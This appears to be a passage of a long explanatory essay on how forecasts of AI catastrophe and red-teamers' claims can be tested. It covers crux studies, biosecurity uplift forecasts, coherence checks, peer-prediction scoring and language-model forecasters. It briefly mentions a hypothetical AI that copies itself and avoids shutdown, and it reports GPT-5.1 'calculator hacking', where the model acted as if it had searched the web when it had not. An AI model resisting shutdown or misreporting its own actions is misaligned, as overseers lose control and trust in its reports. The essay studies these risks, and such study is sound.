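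With only eight raters, one person's strong opinion can dominate an average. The question about bank accounts and elections ranked high partly for this reason, and at least one rater was almost unmoved by each question. The same eight people also did the first quick screening, and several interview questions reached the final comparison because these raters had already found them informative. The comparison is a fair test of the whole procedure, but it doesn't show that interviews alone produce better questions.

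Forecasters also found the task hard. Many first gave answers that broke the balance formula, because the catastrophe branch after C alone exceeded their total for the catastrophe. The survey software flagged the error and asked them to revise. This made their final numbers more consistent, but that consistency is weaker evidence of clear thinking than if they had reached it without a warning.

### Two camps and their cruxes

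In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues used similar trees to find out why 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics disagreed. The two groups read, argued and met on video calls over eight weeks in the spring of 2023. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 moved from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' moved from 0.10% to 0.12%.

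Both sides looked for cruxes, meaning nearer-term events whose outcome would change somebody's estimate. They forecast 37 questions, all but one with deadlines around 2030. Some of these questions follow, with each group's median answers.

| Event by about 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Catastrophe if it happens: concerned | Catastrophe if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
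| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| AI solves one of several famous mathematics problems | 10% | 20% | 20% | 0.12% |
| The US government requires testing before release | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.10% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
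| Two great powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |

The numbers in a row can come from different people, so they needn't balance. Rosenberg and colleagues asked only for the estimate if the event happens, and used the balance formula to calculate the estimate if it doesn't.

The biggest disagreement in the table, about compulsory testing, is useless as a crux because the median member of each group thought the answer would not affect the risk. This is true even though the concerned group will have been the better forecasters by 8 to 1 if the law passes. Among the questions with deadlines around 2030, the most valuable to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This makes sense because such people would presumably have a reason for changing their minds, but the question only compares one opinion with another, and a whole group could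 still be wrong after changing its mind.

The best crux for bringing the sides together was the first row, a finding by METR or a similar organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. For a typical pair of opponents, with forecasts of 22.9% and 0.2%, it would close about one percentage point of the gap, or 5%. The more concerned forecaster gave the finding a 31.5% chance. Her forecast would rise to 30.5% if it came and fall to 19.4% if it didn't, while her opponent's would stay near 0.2% either way. The gap would therefore narrow only if the evaluators found nothing, and a positive finding would widen it.

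How much the gap can be expected to shrink also depends on whose probability of C is right. If the concerned member's 31.5% is right, her rises and falls cancel out and the average gap stays the same. If her opponent's 15% is right, the gap shrinks by about 1.8 points on average. Rosenberg and colleagues used a compromise of about 22%. A coherent person can't expect evidence to move her in a particular direction, so two people can expect to converge only if at least one of them is wrong about the probability of C.

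Conditional estimates can also be unsteady. Participants answered two of the questions twice, once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour. One question asked about two AI disasters in succession, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second ten times as large. The concerned group's median estimate of a catastrophe given these disasters was 37% in the quick forecast and 17% in the long one, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.32% to 1.3%. The longer version included some clarifications, and in a group of 11 a median can jump when one or two people change their answers. Even so, the disasters raised the concerned group's median above its starting estimate in the quick forecast and lowered it below that estimate in the long one.

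### A crux that has come true

One crux was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining Hilbert problems or a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030. AI solved the Millennium problem about fluid flow in September 2026, which appears to meet the condition, though a panel at Open Philanthropy makes the formal ruling.

The sceptics had given the event a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the sceptics forecast it better, by 2 to 1. But neither group had said the result would change its forecast of catastrophe much. The question's value was zero for the median sceptic and 0.29% of the maximum for the median concerned participant. The solution is therefore some evidence about which group better predicted AI's ability to do mathematics, but almost none about which is right about catastrophe.

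Another crux, whether AI will forecast more accurately than a team of ten superforecasters in 2030, is close but unsettled. The concerned group gave this a 33% chance and the sceptics 19%. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had matched superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, disputes how much the benchmark's market questions reveal. Forecasters see the market price before they answer, and by 11 August none of the 527 on the leaderboard had clearly beaten it. Anyone who copied the price would have outscored 442 of them. The leaderboard can't resolve the crux, which specifies a fixed set of 100 questions, half without an easy base rate.

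### When AI matched the virologists

Biology provides a more useful case, because forecasters had said that a specific advance in AI would change their forecasts substantially. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

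The forecasts therefore put C much too late, as most forecasts of AI progress do. Experts who meant what they said about the risk should then have multiplied their estimates of it by about five.

Some indirect evidence suggests that people in the field didn't do this. Later in 2025 the institute asked 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts, about a similar outbreak in the same year. Their median was again 0.3%, even though their question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage with fewer deaths. This was not the same group as before, though the two may have partly overlapped, and some of its members may not have known about the test result. A forecaster might also have had a good reason to break her promise. When she imagined AI matching virologists on the test, she may have pictured the far more capable AI of the 2030s. AI matched them years earlier, so she could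 reasonably conclude that the test was easier than she had thought and that passing it meant less.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a related problem in their own study. When asked to suppose that an AI system resists shutdown, a worried forecaster may imagine a system that defies governments, while a sceptic imagines a harmless program that meets the definition on a technicality. Their conditional forecasts could then be very different even if they might react in the same way to any actual event. So when a forecaster doesn't update as promised, the reason may be that the event was badly specified or that the forecaster is stubborn.

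### The laboratory trial

The 77 forecasters were taking part in a better test of such promises. A nonprofit called Active Site had randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks for eight weeks, either with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

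| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Most forecasters expected the models to help a great deal, but the trial found no significant effect. Superforecasters came closest and virologists were furthest off, though the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The trial result is also imprecise, because these percentages represent about five successes in one trial arm and four in the other. A trial this small could easily have missed a modest benefit.

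Forecasters' accuracy in predicting the trial was a poor guide to their views about the risk of an outbreak. The 15 most accurate forecasters gave the outbreak a median estimate of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, compared with 0.005% to 1% for everyone, so people who were equally good at predicting the trial could differ by a factor of 70 about the outbreak.

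Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their risk estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate forecasters, six lowered their estimates, eight left them unchanged and one raised them, and the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters what they would believe about the risk given different results from a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with language models succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. By these answers, a drop in the success rate from 25% to 5% should cut the estimated risk by more than half. The forecasters had just seen a similar gap between the success rate they expected, 27%, and the actual result, 5.2%, yet their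 median estimate of the risk fell by only a third.

This comparison is rough, because a result from 2025 is weaker evidence about 2028 than a result from 2026 would be, so a smaller change could be reasonable. In geopolitical tournaments, the most accurate forecasters also tend to revise often and by small amounts. The 30 people who didn't change their estimates may have predicted the result correctly or thought it irrelevant. Medians can't distinguish between these explanations, so a proper test would compare each person's second estimate with the one they had said they would give if that result occurred.

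The second survey also showed much closer agreement about the risk. But the forecasters had seen each other's predictions as well as the result, so some may just have moved toward the group.

### What a tree can and can't test

A tree contains three separate claims. The first is P(C), which a tester can score like any other forecast once the outcomes of enough events are known. The second is the forecaster's prediction of what she will believe once she knows whether C happened, which a tester can check by asking her again. The third is that her probability for the catastrophe after C is correct, and this remains as untested as her original estimate.

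Suppose two forecasters both give C a 10% chance. One says C would raise her estimate of a catastrophe to 2%, and the other says 10%. C happens, and both revise their estimates as they said they would. They now have identical records, although their estimates of a catastrophe differ by a factor of five.

Forecasters can at least test the earlier links in a tree with several layers. In biology, such a tree would run from a high score on a virology test to practical help for novices, and then to an epidemic. The laboratory trial tested the first of these links. Models from the generation that had matched virologists on written tests gave novices no detectable help in the laboratory, so the first link was weaker than many forecasters had assumed. The link from successful novices to an epidemic is still a matter of judgment. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expect novices with language models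 to succeed 7% of the time if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030, so later trials could test these forecasters again.

An outsider can learn more from a crux than the participants do. If she starts by trusting the two camps equally, her estimate for the catastrophe is about 12%. If METR then reports the dangerous abilities in the first row of the cruxes table, the evidence will favour the concerned group by 25 to 1, and her estimate will rise to about 24%. If the deadline passes without such a report, the evidence will favour the sceptics by only 1.3 to 1, and her estimate will fall to about 10%. Both updates assume that the camp with the better forecasts of METR's findings is also more likely to be right about catastrophe, which is the problem of transfer again. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to look for evidence on this when more questions resolve in 2030, by checking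 whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on long-run risk.

### Conditional forecasts are not causal ones

A conditional forecast also doesn't show what C would cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 1% risk. A new law would halve the risk in either case, and legislators have an 80% chance of passing it in the dangerous case and a 10% chance in the safer one. The probability of catastrophe is then 4.5% if the law passes and 2.6% if it doesn't. The risk is higher with the law only because legislators are more likely to pass it when AI is dangerous, but a minister who saw just those two numbers might conclude that the law is harmful and vote against it.

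Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could read their questions as asking what an event would cause or what it would indicate about the world, and they think most read them the second way. One participant would have become more worried if METR found dangerous abilities, because the finding would mean that powerful AI was arriving sooner. Another would have become less worried, because it would mean that evaluators were good at finding such abilities in time. Both answers are reasonable, but we can't tell from either whether METR's work makes the world safer.

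Researchers can get closer to a causal answer by holding the circumstances constant. In the biosecurity survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI models had safeguards and that companies selling synthetic genetic material had to screen customers and orders. Since the AI capability was the same in both cases, the difference mostly reflects these measures. It is still a judgment, since no one has observed either scenario.

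### Games that can be replayed

Language models could fill in large trees far more cheaply than experts, but their forecasts vary considerably from one run to the next. Some forecasting systems have a model revise its probability each time it reads new evidence. Although this resembles applying Bayes' rule, the formula for such revisions, the model generates each new number much as it generates any other text, so the numbers need not satisfy the balance formula. A program can correct the arithmetic afterwards, but the conditional estimates may still be inaccurate.

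Simulated games can be used to check those estimates, whether they come from people or models, because a tester can replay a game from the same position many times, as in the experiment with computerised car races. A strategy game could include arms races, accidents and an occasional disaster. If the disaster happens in 1% of games, a warning event happens in 10%, and the disaster follows the warning 5% of the time, 10,000 games will contain about 1,000 warnings and 50 disasters after them. That is enough to estimate the 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, and to show that a forecast of 1% or 20% is wrong.

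The tester could also force the warning event to happen in some games and leave it to chance in others, to separate what the event causes from what it only signals. Someone who did well across many different games would have shown skill at conditional forecasting. But that skill would concern links that a designer had written into the games' rules, and people disagree about which links hold for AI.

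## Can forecasts be checked against logic and against each other?

A tester can find some mistakes in a forecaster's probabilities without an outcome, by comparing the probabilities with each other or with other people's. To check them against outcomes she has to wait, even in a game that she can replay.

### Rules that every set of probabilities must obey

A person's probabilities are coherent if together they follow the rules of probability. The probability she gives to an AI catastrophe by 2050 can't be lower than the one she gives to a catastrophe by 2030, because any catastrophe by 2030 has also happened by 2050. Her probability of extinction can't exceed her probability of losing at least a tenth of humanity. Her overall estimate must also equal the average of her estimates under each scenario in a conditional tree, weighted by how likely she thinks each scenario is.

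People break even the simplest of these rules. One participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher chance by 2030 than by 2050. That is a mistake whether or not the event happens, because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

The balance rule is harder to apply to published forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP experts about a catastrophe under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

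| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Implied chance of rapid progress | 24% | 25% | 38% |

The last row assumes only two scenarios. For 2050, the overall 2% lies a quarter of the way from 1% to 5%, so rapid progress would need a 25% chance. Both scenarios describe AI in 2030, so the chance of rapid progress should be the same in every column, but it varies.

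This doesn't prove that any expert was incoherent, because progress could fall between the two scenarios and each median may come from a different person. Here are three invented forecasters who all obey the balance rule.

| Forecaster | If slow | If rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Second | 0% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Third | 4% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
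| Median | 0% | 4% | 50% | 4% |

The medians in the bottom row should average 2%, but the overall median is 4%. Someone who saw only the medians of 0%, 4% and 4% would conclude that the group was certain of rapid progress.

Rules about order do hold for medians. If every member of a panel thinks an event is at least as likely by 2050 as by 2030, the panel's median will be at least as high for 2050, so a lower median for the later date would mean that at least one member's forecasts were incoherent. Rules that involve adding or multiplying have to be checked person by person. When the institute compared AI risk with the risk of a catastrophe from any cause, it calculated the ratio for each expert and then took the median, which was 67% for this century if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

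A forecaster can pass all these checks and still be wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 25% chance and puts the risk at 1% if progress is slow, 5% if it is rapid and 2% overall. If she multiplied all three risks by ten, she would have 10%, 50% and 20%, and the overall risk would still equal the weighted average of the other two. Multiplying her forecasts for different deadlines by ten would also keep them in the right order, so no check of this kind can show which set is closer to the truth.

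### The same question in percentages and in odds

A coherent forecaster should also give the same answer however the question is worded. The tournament's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, with 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a coin flip, death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn's chance of becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked them to answer by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

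| Median answer | In percentages | In odds, with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The public thought extinction was 15,000 times as likely as death by lightning under the first method, and 50 times less likely under the second. Whatever the true probability of extinction, at least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of more than 800.

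We can't tell which, because either method could have distorted the answers. Someone who thinks in whole percentages may treat 1% as the smallest possible answer, while someone who has just read about lightning and presidents may feel expected to give a very large X. The follow-up survey also introduced the odds format and the rare examples together. Readers who discussed the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested separating them by showing one group the rare examples as percentages and another group odds with more common examples, such as rolling a five.

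An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected the wording to affect experts and superforecasters less, because many experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If different wording changed the LEAP experts' answers by only a factor of ten, their 2% for 2050 could have been 0.2%.

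The tournament's experts may also have been influenced by numbers they had read. The background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, and four of them were 5%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 3%. One participant suspected that many people saw 10% as the pessimists' figure and didn't want to go above it.

So a forecaster who is well calibrated in one format may not be in another. Doing well on ordinary questions in percentages doesn't show that her 1% means one in a hundred rather than one in a million. A tester could find out which format produces more accurate answers by asking the same experts questions in both, including some about rare events with known frequencies.

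### How much should a forecast move?

Coherence also limits how people revise their forecasts, since a forecaster who expects her probability to rise should already have raised it. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) turned this principle into a test that needs only a record of her forecasts.

The test compares a forecaster's movement, which is the sum of her squared revisions, with the reduction in her uncertainty. If her probability is π, her uncertainty is π(1 − π), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If she is coherent, her movement must on average equal the reduction in her uncertainty.

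Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance that two fair coins, tossed one after the other, both land heads. She starts at 25%, so her uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. If the first coin lands heads, she moves to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, so her total movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. If it lands tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. Each case happens half the time, so her average movement is 0.1875, which equals the uncertainty that the tosses remove.

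A forecaster who repeatedly makes large swings without becoming more certain fails the test. A coherent forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement above 5, the equivalent of more than twenty swings between 25% and 75%.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 people in the Good Judgment Project, who made 593,218 forecasts about 291 events. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair during sports matches moved only about 5% too much, and about 1% once the researchers removed very small trades.

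The test can miss a wrong starting probability, which is a serious error for catastrophes because people disagree mostly about the starting point. In a simulation, forecasters started from 60% when they should have started from 50%, but revised correctly after that. With 100 series of forecasts, the test rejected them 6% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected for forecasters who made no mistake.

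Calibrated forecasts can still move too much or too little. If a forecaster bases each forecast only on the latest piece of news, her forecasts may match the frequencies perfectly, but they will keep moving without ever settling. One baseball website's win probabilities were well calibrated but moved about 7% less than they should have.

This test also needs a large sample when probabilities are small. Augenblick and Rabin recommend it only for data with a total movement of at least 3. A coherent forecaster who starts at 2% and follows the question until it resolves will move by an average of 0.0196, so a tester would need about 150 such questions. If the forecasts started at 0.3%, the tester would need about 1,000.

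When a forecast is near zero, its excess movement is also almost equal to its net rise. If the LEAP experts raised their 0.3% forecast in every survey, nearly all of the increase would count as excess movement. But this would be weak evidence of a mistake, because all the revisions would concern a single event.

### Does coherence predict accuracy?

If coherent forecasters are usually more accurate, coherence could help us choose whom to trust even when outcomes are missing. The evidence in people is indirect. Training in geopolitical tournaments improved accuracy partly by changing the size of people's revisions. The best forecasters typically make small, frequent revisions, which produce little movement (the sum of squared revisions). Ten revisions of one percentage point add 0.001, while a single revision of ten points adds 0.01. But a forecaster can also make small revisions because she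 reacts too slowly, which is itself a mistake.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested language models more directly, by giving them sets of logically related questions and measuring how badly the answers conflicted. Its main measure is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against a model's probabilities. If a model gives each of the two main parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can make money whoever wins. The paper also compared each model's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions whose answers were known.

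| Check | Correlation on forecasting-site questions | Correlation on news questions |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" is at least as likely as either alone, and no likelier than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional and overall estimates balance | 0.20 | −0.11 |
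| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A positive correlation means less consistent models were also less accurate. The check on conditional probabilities predicted accuracy well, but the balance rule, which conditional trees depend on, hardly predicted it. With a second measure of inconsistency, the correlation for the balance rule was 0.77 on the first set of questions and 0.06 on the other.

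Some of the overall relationship exists because better models are better at everything. The models' error rates on the MMLU exam questions correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.55 and 0.38, not much lower than the correlations for all ten consistency checks. The study also used only a small range of models, all from 2024.

Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve a model by adjusting its answers until they were more consistent. The adjusted answers did better on the checks used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more accurate. A model can pass several checks by giving 50% as its answer to every question. Training for accuracy seems more promising, because when other researchers trained a small model to forecast accurately, its long-term forecasts also became much more consistent.

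These results are weak evidence about rare events. Paleka and colleagues count a violation when the guaranteed profit reaches 0.01, roughly what a trader could make from a model that gave an event 50% and its opposite 60%. Suppose a model gives a catastrophe 0.1% and "no catastrophe" 99%. The second answer implies a 1% risk, ten times the first, but by their formula the profit is only 0.0047, so the model passes. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, which also barely changes when a probability this small is off by a factor of ten.

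### Paying people to predict each other

A forecaster can be coherent without having thought hard about the question. Proper scoring rules normally give her a reason to try, but they need an outcome to score against. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews several methods that use other people's answers in place of the outcome.

The simplest method is reciprocal scoring. The organiser divides good forecasters into two separate teams and pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) argues that a forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth does best by looking for the truth herself.

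Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's answers can win without doing any research. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must each predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They win if all three research the question and arrive at 500 million, but they also win if all three write zero. The organiser can discourage this by recruiting someone known to work hard whatever the others do, because the others then have to do the research to match her answer.

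Private information is a harder problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure but important article will lose money by using it if nobody on the other team has read it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, because if each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, however, that rises to 60%. In disputes about AI, both sides have often read the same arguments and one side rejects them. A larger team doesn't help there, because a forecaster who thinks the other team is wrong still earns more by predicting its mistake.

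Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve by the end of the month, on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third by lottery. The table gives median errors in standard deviations relative to the lottery group's average, so lower numbers are better.

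| What the prizes rewarded | Error of the central forecast | Error of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Nothing (lottery) | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For central forecasts, predicting superforecasters' forecasts therefore worked about as well as predicting the outcome, and for full ranges it worked slightly worse. But participants were forecasting ordinary quantities a few weeks ahead, and the superforecasters were more accurate than the other participants. Nobody knows whether the superforecasters' median is a good target for people forecasting an AI catastrophe.

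Proxy scoring applies an ordinary scoring rule but replaces the outcome with a number calculated from the group's forecasts. *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019) describes a version that uses the group's average, pushed toward 0% or 100%. On ordinary questions, the adjusted average is often close to unbiased. For a rare event, the same adjustment can cut the average tenfold, and the rule would then reward people for giving the lower number whether or not the adjustment was justified.

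Surrogate scoring uses the group's forecasts to guess whether each event happened, estimates how often such guesses are wrong, and corrects the scores for those errors. If the estimated error rates are right, forecasters get the same scores on average as they would if the tester knew the outcomes. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) reports that on seven sets of human judgments, such scores ranked answers in much the same order as scores based on the outcomes.

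Small errors in the correction matter a lot when events are rare. Suppose 1% of the events happen, and the guesses also wrongly mark 1% of the others as having happened. If the tester assumes there are no false alarms, her scores will favour someone who says about 2%. *Replication Markets* (2020) used surrogate scoring to judge predictions about scientific claims, and cautions that without the true answers it can't claim much about whether it found the best experts.

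Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each possible answer. Suppose 30% of a panel say that the risk from AI is above 1%, but the panel had predicted that only 20% would. Each person in that 30% scores ln(30/20) ≈ 0.41, and everyone else scores ln(70/80) ≈ −0.13. People also score higher for predicting the others' answers accurately.

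This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. Someone with an unusual view usually expects it to be more common than other people do, so she expects the honest answer to score well. Karger and colleagues cite online surveys in which the method made people more honest. Unlike reciprocal scoring, it can reward minority views, but an honest minority may still be wrong.

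### Good predictors of other people gave lower risks

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the experts and superforecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

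| AI-caused extinction | All in the group | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.088% |
| AI experts, by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.08% |

If people who understand others' views also understand the world better, this is a reason to prefer the lower estimates. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend using such measures alongside ordinary accuracy, and argue that even a modest improvement in forecasts over one to five years could save very many lives.

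The scores may instead measure conformity, or familiarity with a particular group. Superforecasters beat experts at this task only because they predicted other superforecasters better, and the two groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so they could know each other's opinions without knowing more about AI.

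The scoring rule can also favour low estimates. Suppose everyone assumes that others share their estimate, and the group's median is 0.38%. Someone who believes 0% misses the median by 0.38 percentage points, while someone who believes 10% misses it by 9.62. If the score depends on squared distance, as in the 2021 experiment, the second person's penalty is about 640 times as large. People with low estimates would then look like better judges of others even if nobody had any insight into what others think.

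Accuracy on the tournament's resolved questions had almost no relationship with estimates of long-run risk, which slightly supports the sceptical reading. A stronger test would take people who hold the same view of AI risk but differ in how well they predict other people's forecasts, and compare their accuracy on AI questions that resolve by 2030.

### Language models as a comparison group

Panels of people who know each other may share mistakes, so comparing them with a different kind of judge is useful. The Automated AI Risk Outlook uses the four highest-scoring eligible AI models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. When the Outlook launched in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results,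 and submits probabilities with its reasons and main sources.

The institute considers these forecasts informative because the best models now match superforecasters on its ForecastBench benchmark. Models can also answer far more questions than people can, since fatigue is not a limit. In a conditional forecast, where each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the forecast probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42.

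| Catastrophe | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The figures in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute and follow the rules about order. The models' forecasts differed more from each other than the two medians did, ranging from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra for an AI catastrophe by 2050. The four models' forecasts are also not independent, because two companies trained all of the models, largely on the same kinds of text.

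The models aren't independent of people either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that models can find human forecasts in their training data or through web searches, and may copy them. AIRO's models search the web for evidence about AI risk, and can easily find the LEAP results and the higher estimates of well-known researchers.

Language models may also make mistakes that people don't. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), who all work at the institute that runs AIRO, found that more capable models made worse forecasts when growth was accelerating and might suddenly stop. They had models forecast quantities such as population and territory in a computer strategy game, giving a range for each. The rank correlation between capability and forecast quality was 0.67 at the shortest horizon but −0.42 at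 the longest, where more capable models tended to do worse.

The error was mostly at the top of the range. More capable models raised their highest estimates to follow the growth but hardly changed their lowest ones. When growth stopped, those high estimates were far too high. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention. The pattern disappeared when growth was linear, even if a crash followed, so crashes alone don't explain it.

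They also found it in real data on COVID-19, American house prices before the 2008 crisis, hyperinflation, and 1,339 seasonal measles outbreaks, but not in influenza, which grew less explosively. Telling the models what the numbers represented improved their forecasts for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. One model's output for Brazilian prices in the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

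A yes-or-no benchmark can miss this problem. When Merrill and colleagues scored the models in the strategy game only on whether a quantity would pass an ordinary threshold, the more capable ones did better again. ForecastBench also uses yes-or-no questions, so matching superforecasters there doesn't show that a model can judge the extreme outcomes AIRO covers.

If AIRO's models make the same mistake about AI progress, their risk estimates are probably too high. But AI has so far kept growing faster than most forecasters expected, and following the trend would have been more accurate than predicting a slowdown. The models in the study were also weaker than AIRO's, and most of the experiments limited the models' reasoning. So we don't know whether AIRO's estimates are wrong in this way.

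AIRO's forecast is 6% and the LEAP experts' is 2%. Both groups answered nearly the same question with access to much of the same public evidence, so at least one of them has probably misjudged the risk. But if next week's AIRO forecast fell to 2%, the agreement wouldn't show that either group was calibrated. The forecast might have fallen for a good reason, or because the LEAP report was among the models' inputs, and the true risk could still be ten times higher or lower.

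## How can a red-teamer's claim about undiscovered failures be tested?

Red-teamers' claims are easier to check than forecasts of catastrophes, because other testers or ordinary users often find the failures they missed within weeks. But a claim like "we found little, so little remains" is too vague to score. For its claim to be tested, a team needs to predict what later testing or real use will reveal, how often, and by when.

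In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted that no new type of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of ChatGPT responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They fixed the scoring rules before they looked at any responses from after the model's release. Their sample contained about 700,000 responses, and they assumed that their audit would notice any new type that appeared at least ten times. A type with a true rate of 0.00286% would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only about 0.5% of such samples. The audit found no such type, and if there were at most ten new types, the chance that it missed any that common was at most 5%.

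The forecast therefore passed, provided that the audit notices any type of misbehaviour that appears ten times. The evidence that it does comes from one earlier case. GPT-5.1 had sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, and Williams and colleagues showed that their audit would have caught this "calculator hacking" before release. But that misbehaviour was fairly common, and the audit could still miss subtler ones. Types below the threshold could also do a lot of harm, since one just below it would occur about 28,000 times a day in a service that gives a billion responses a day.

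### Failures that appear only once

Suppose a team makes 2,000 attempts to get a model to misbehave and sorts the failures into kinds. Twelve kinds appear exactly once, and the rest appear more than once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt shows a new kind is 12/2,000, or 0.6%. If the attempts were shuffled, the last one would show a new kind only if that kind appeared nowhere else, which is true of 12 of the 2,000 attempts. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953 after working with Alan Turing on code breaking at Bletchley Park, according to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025).

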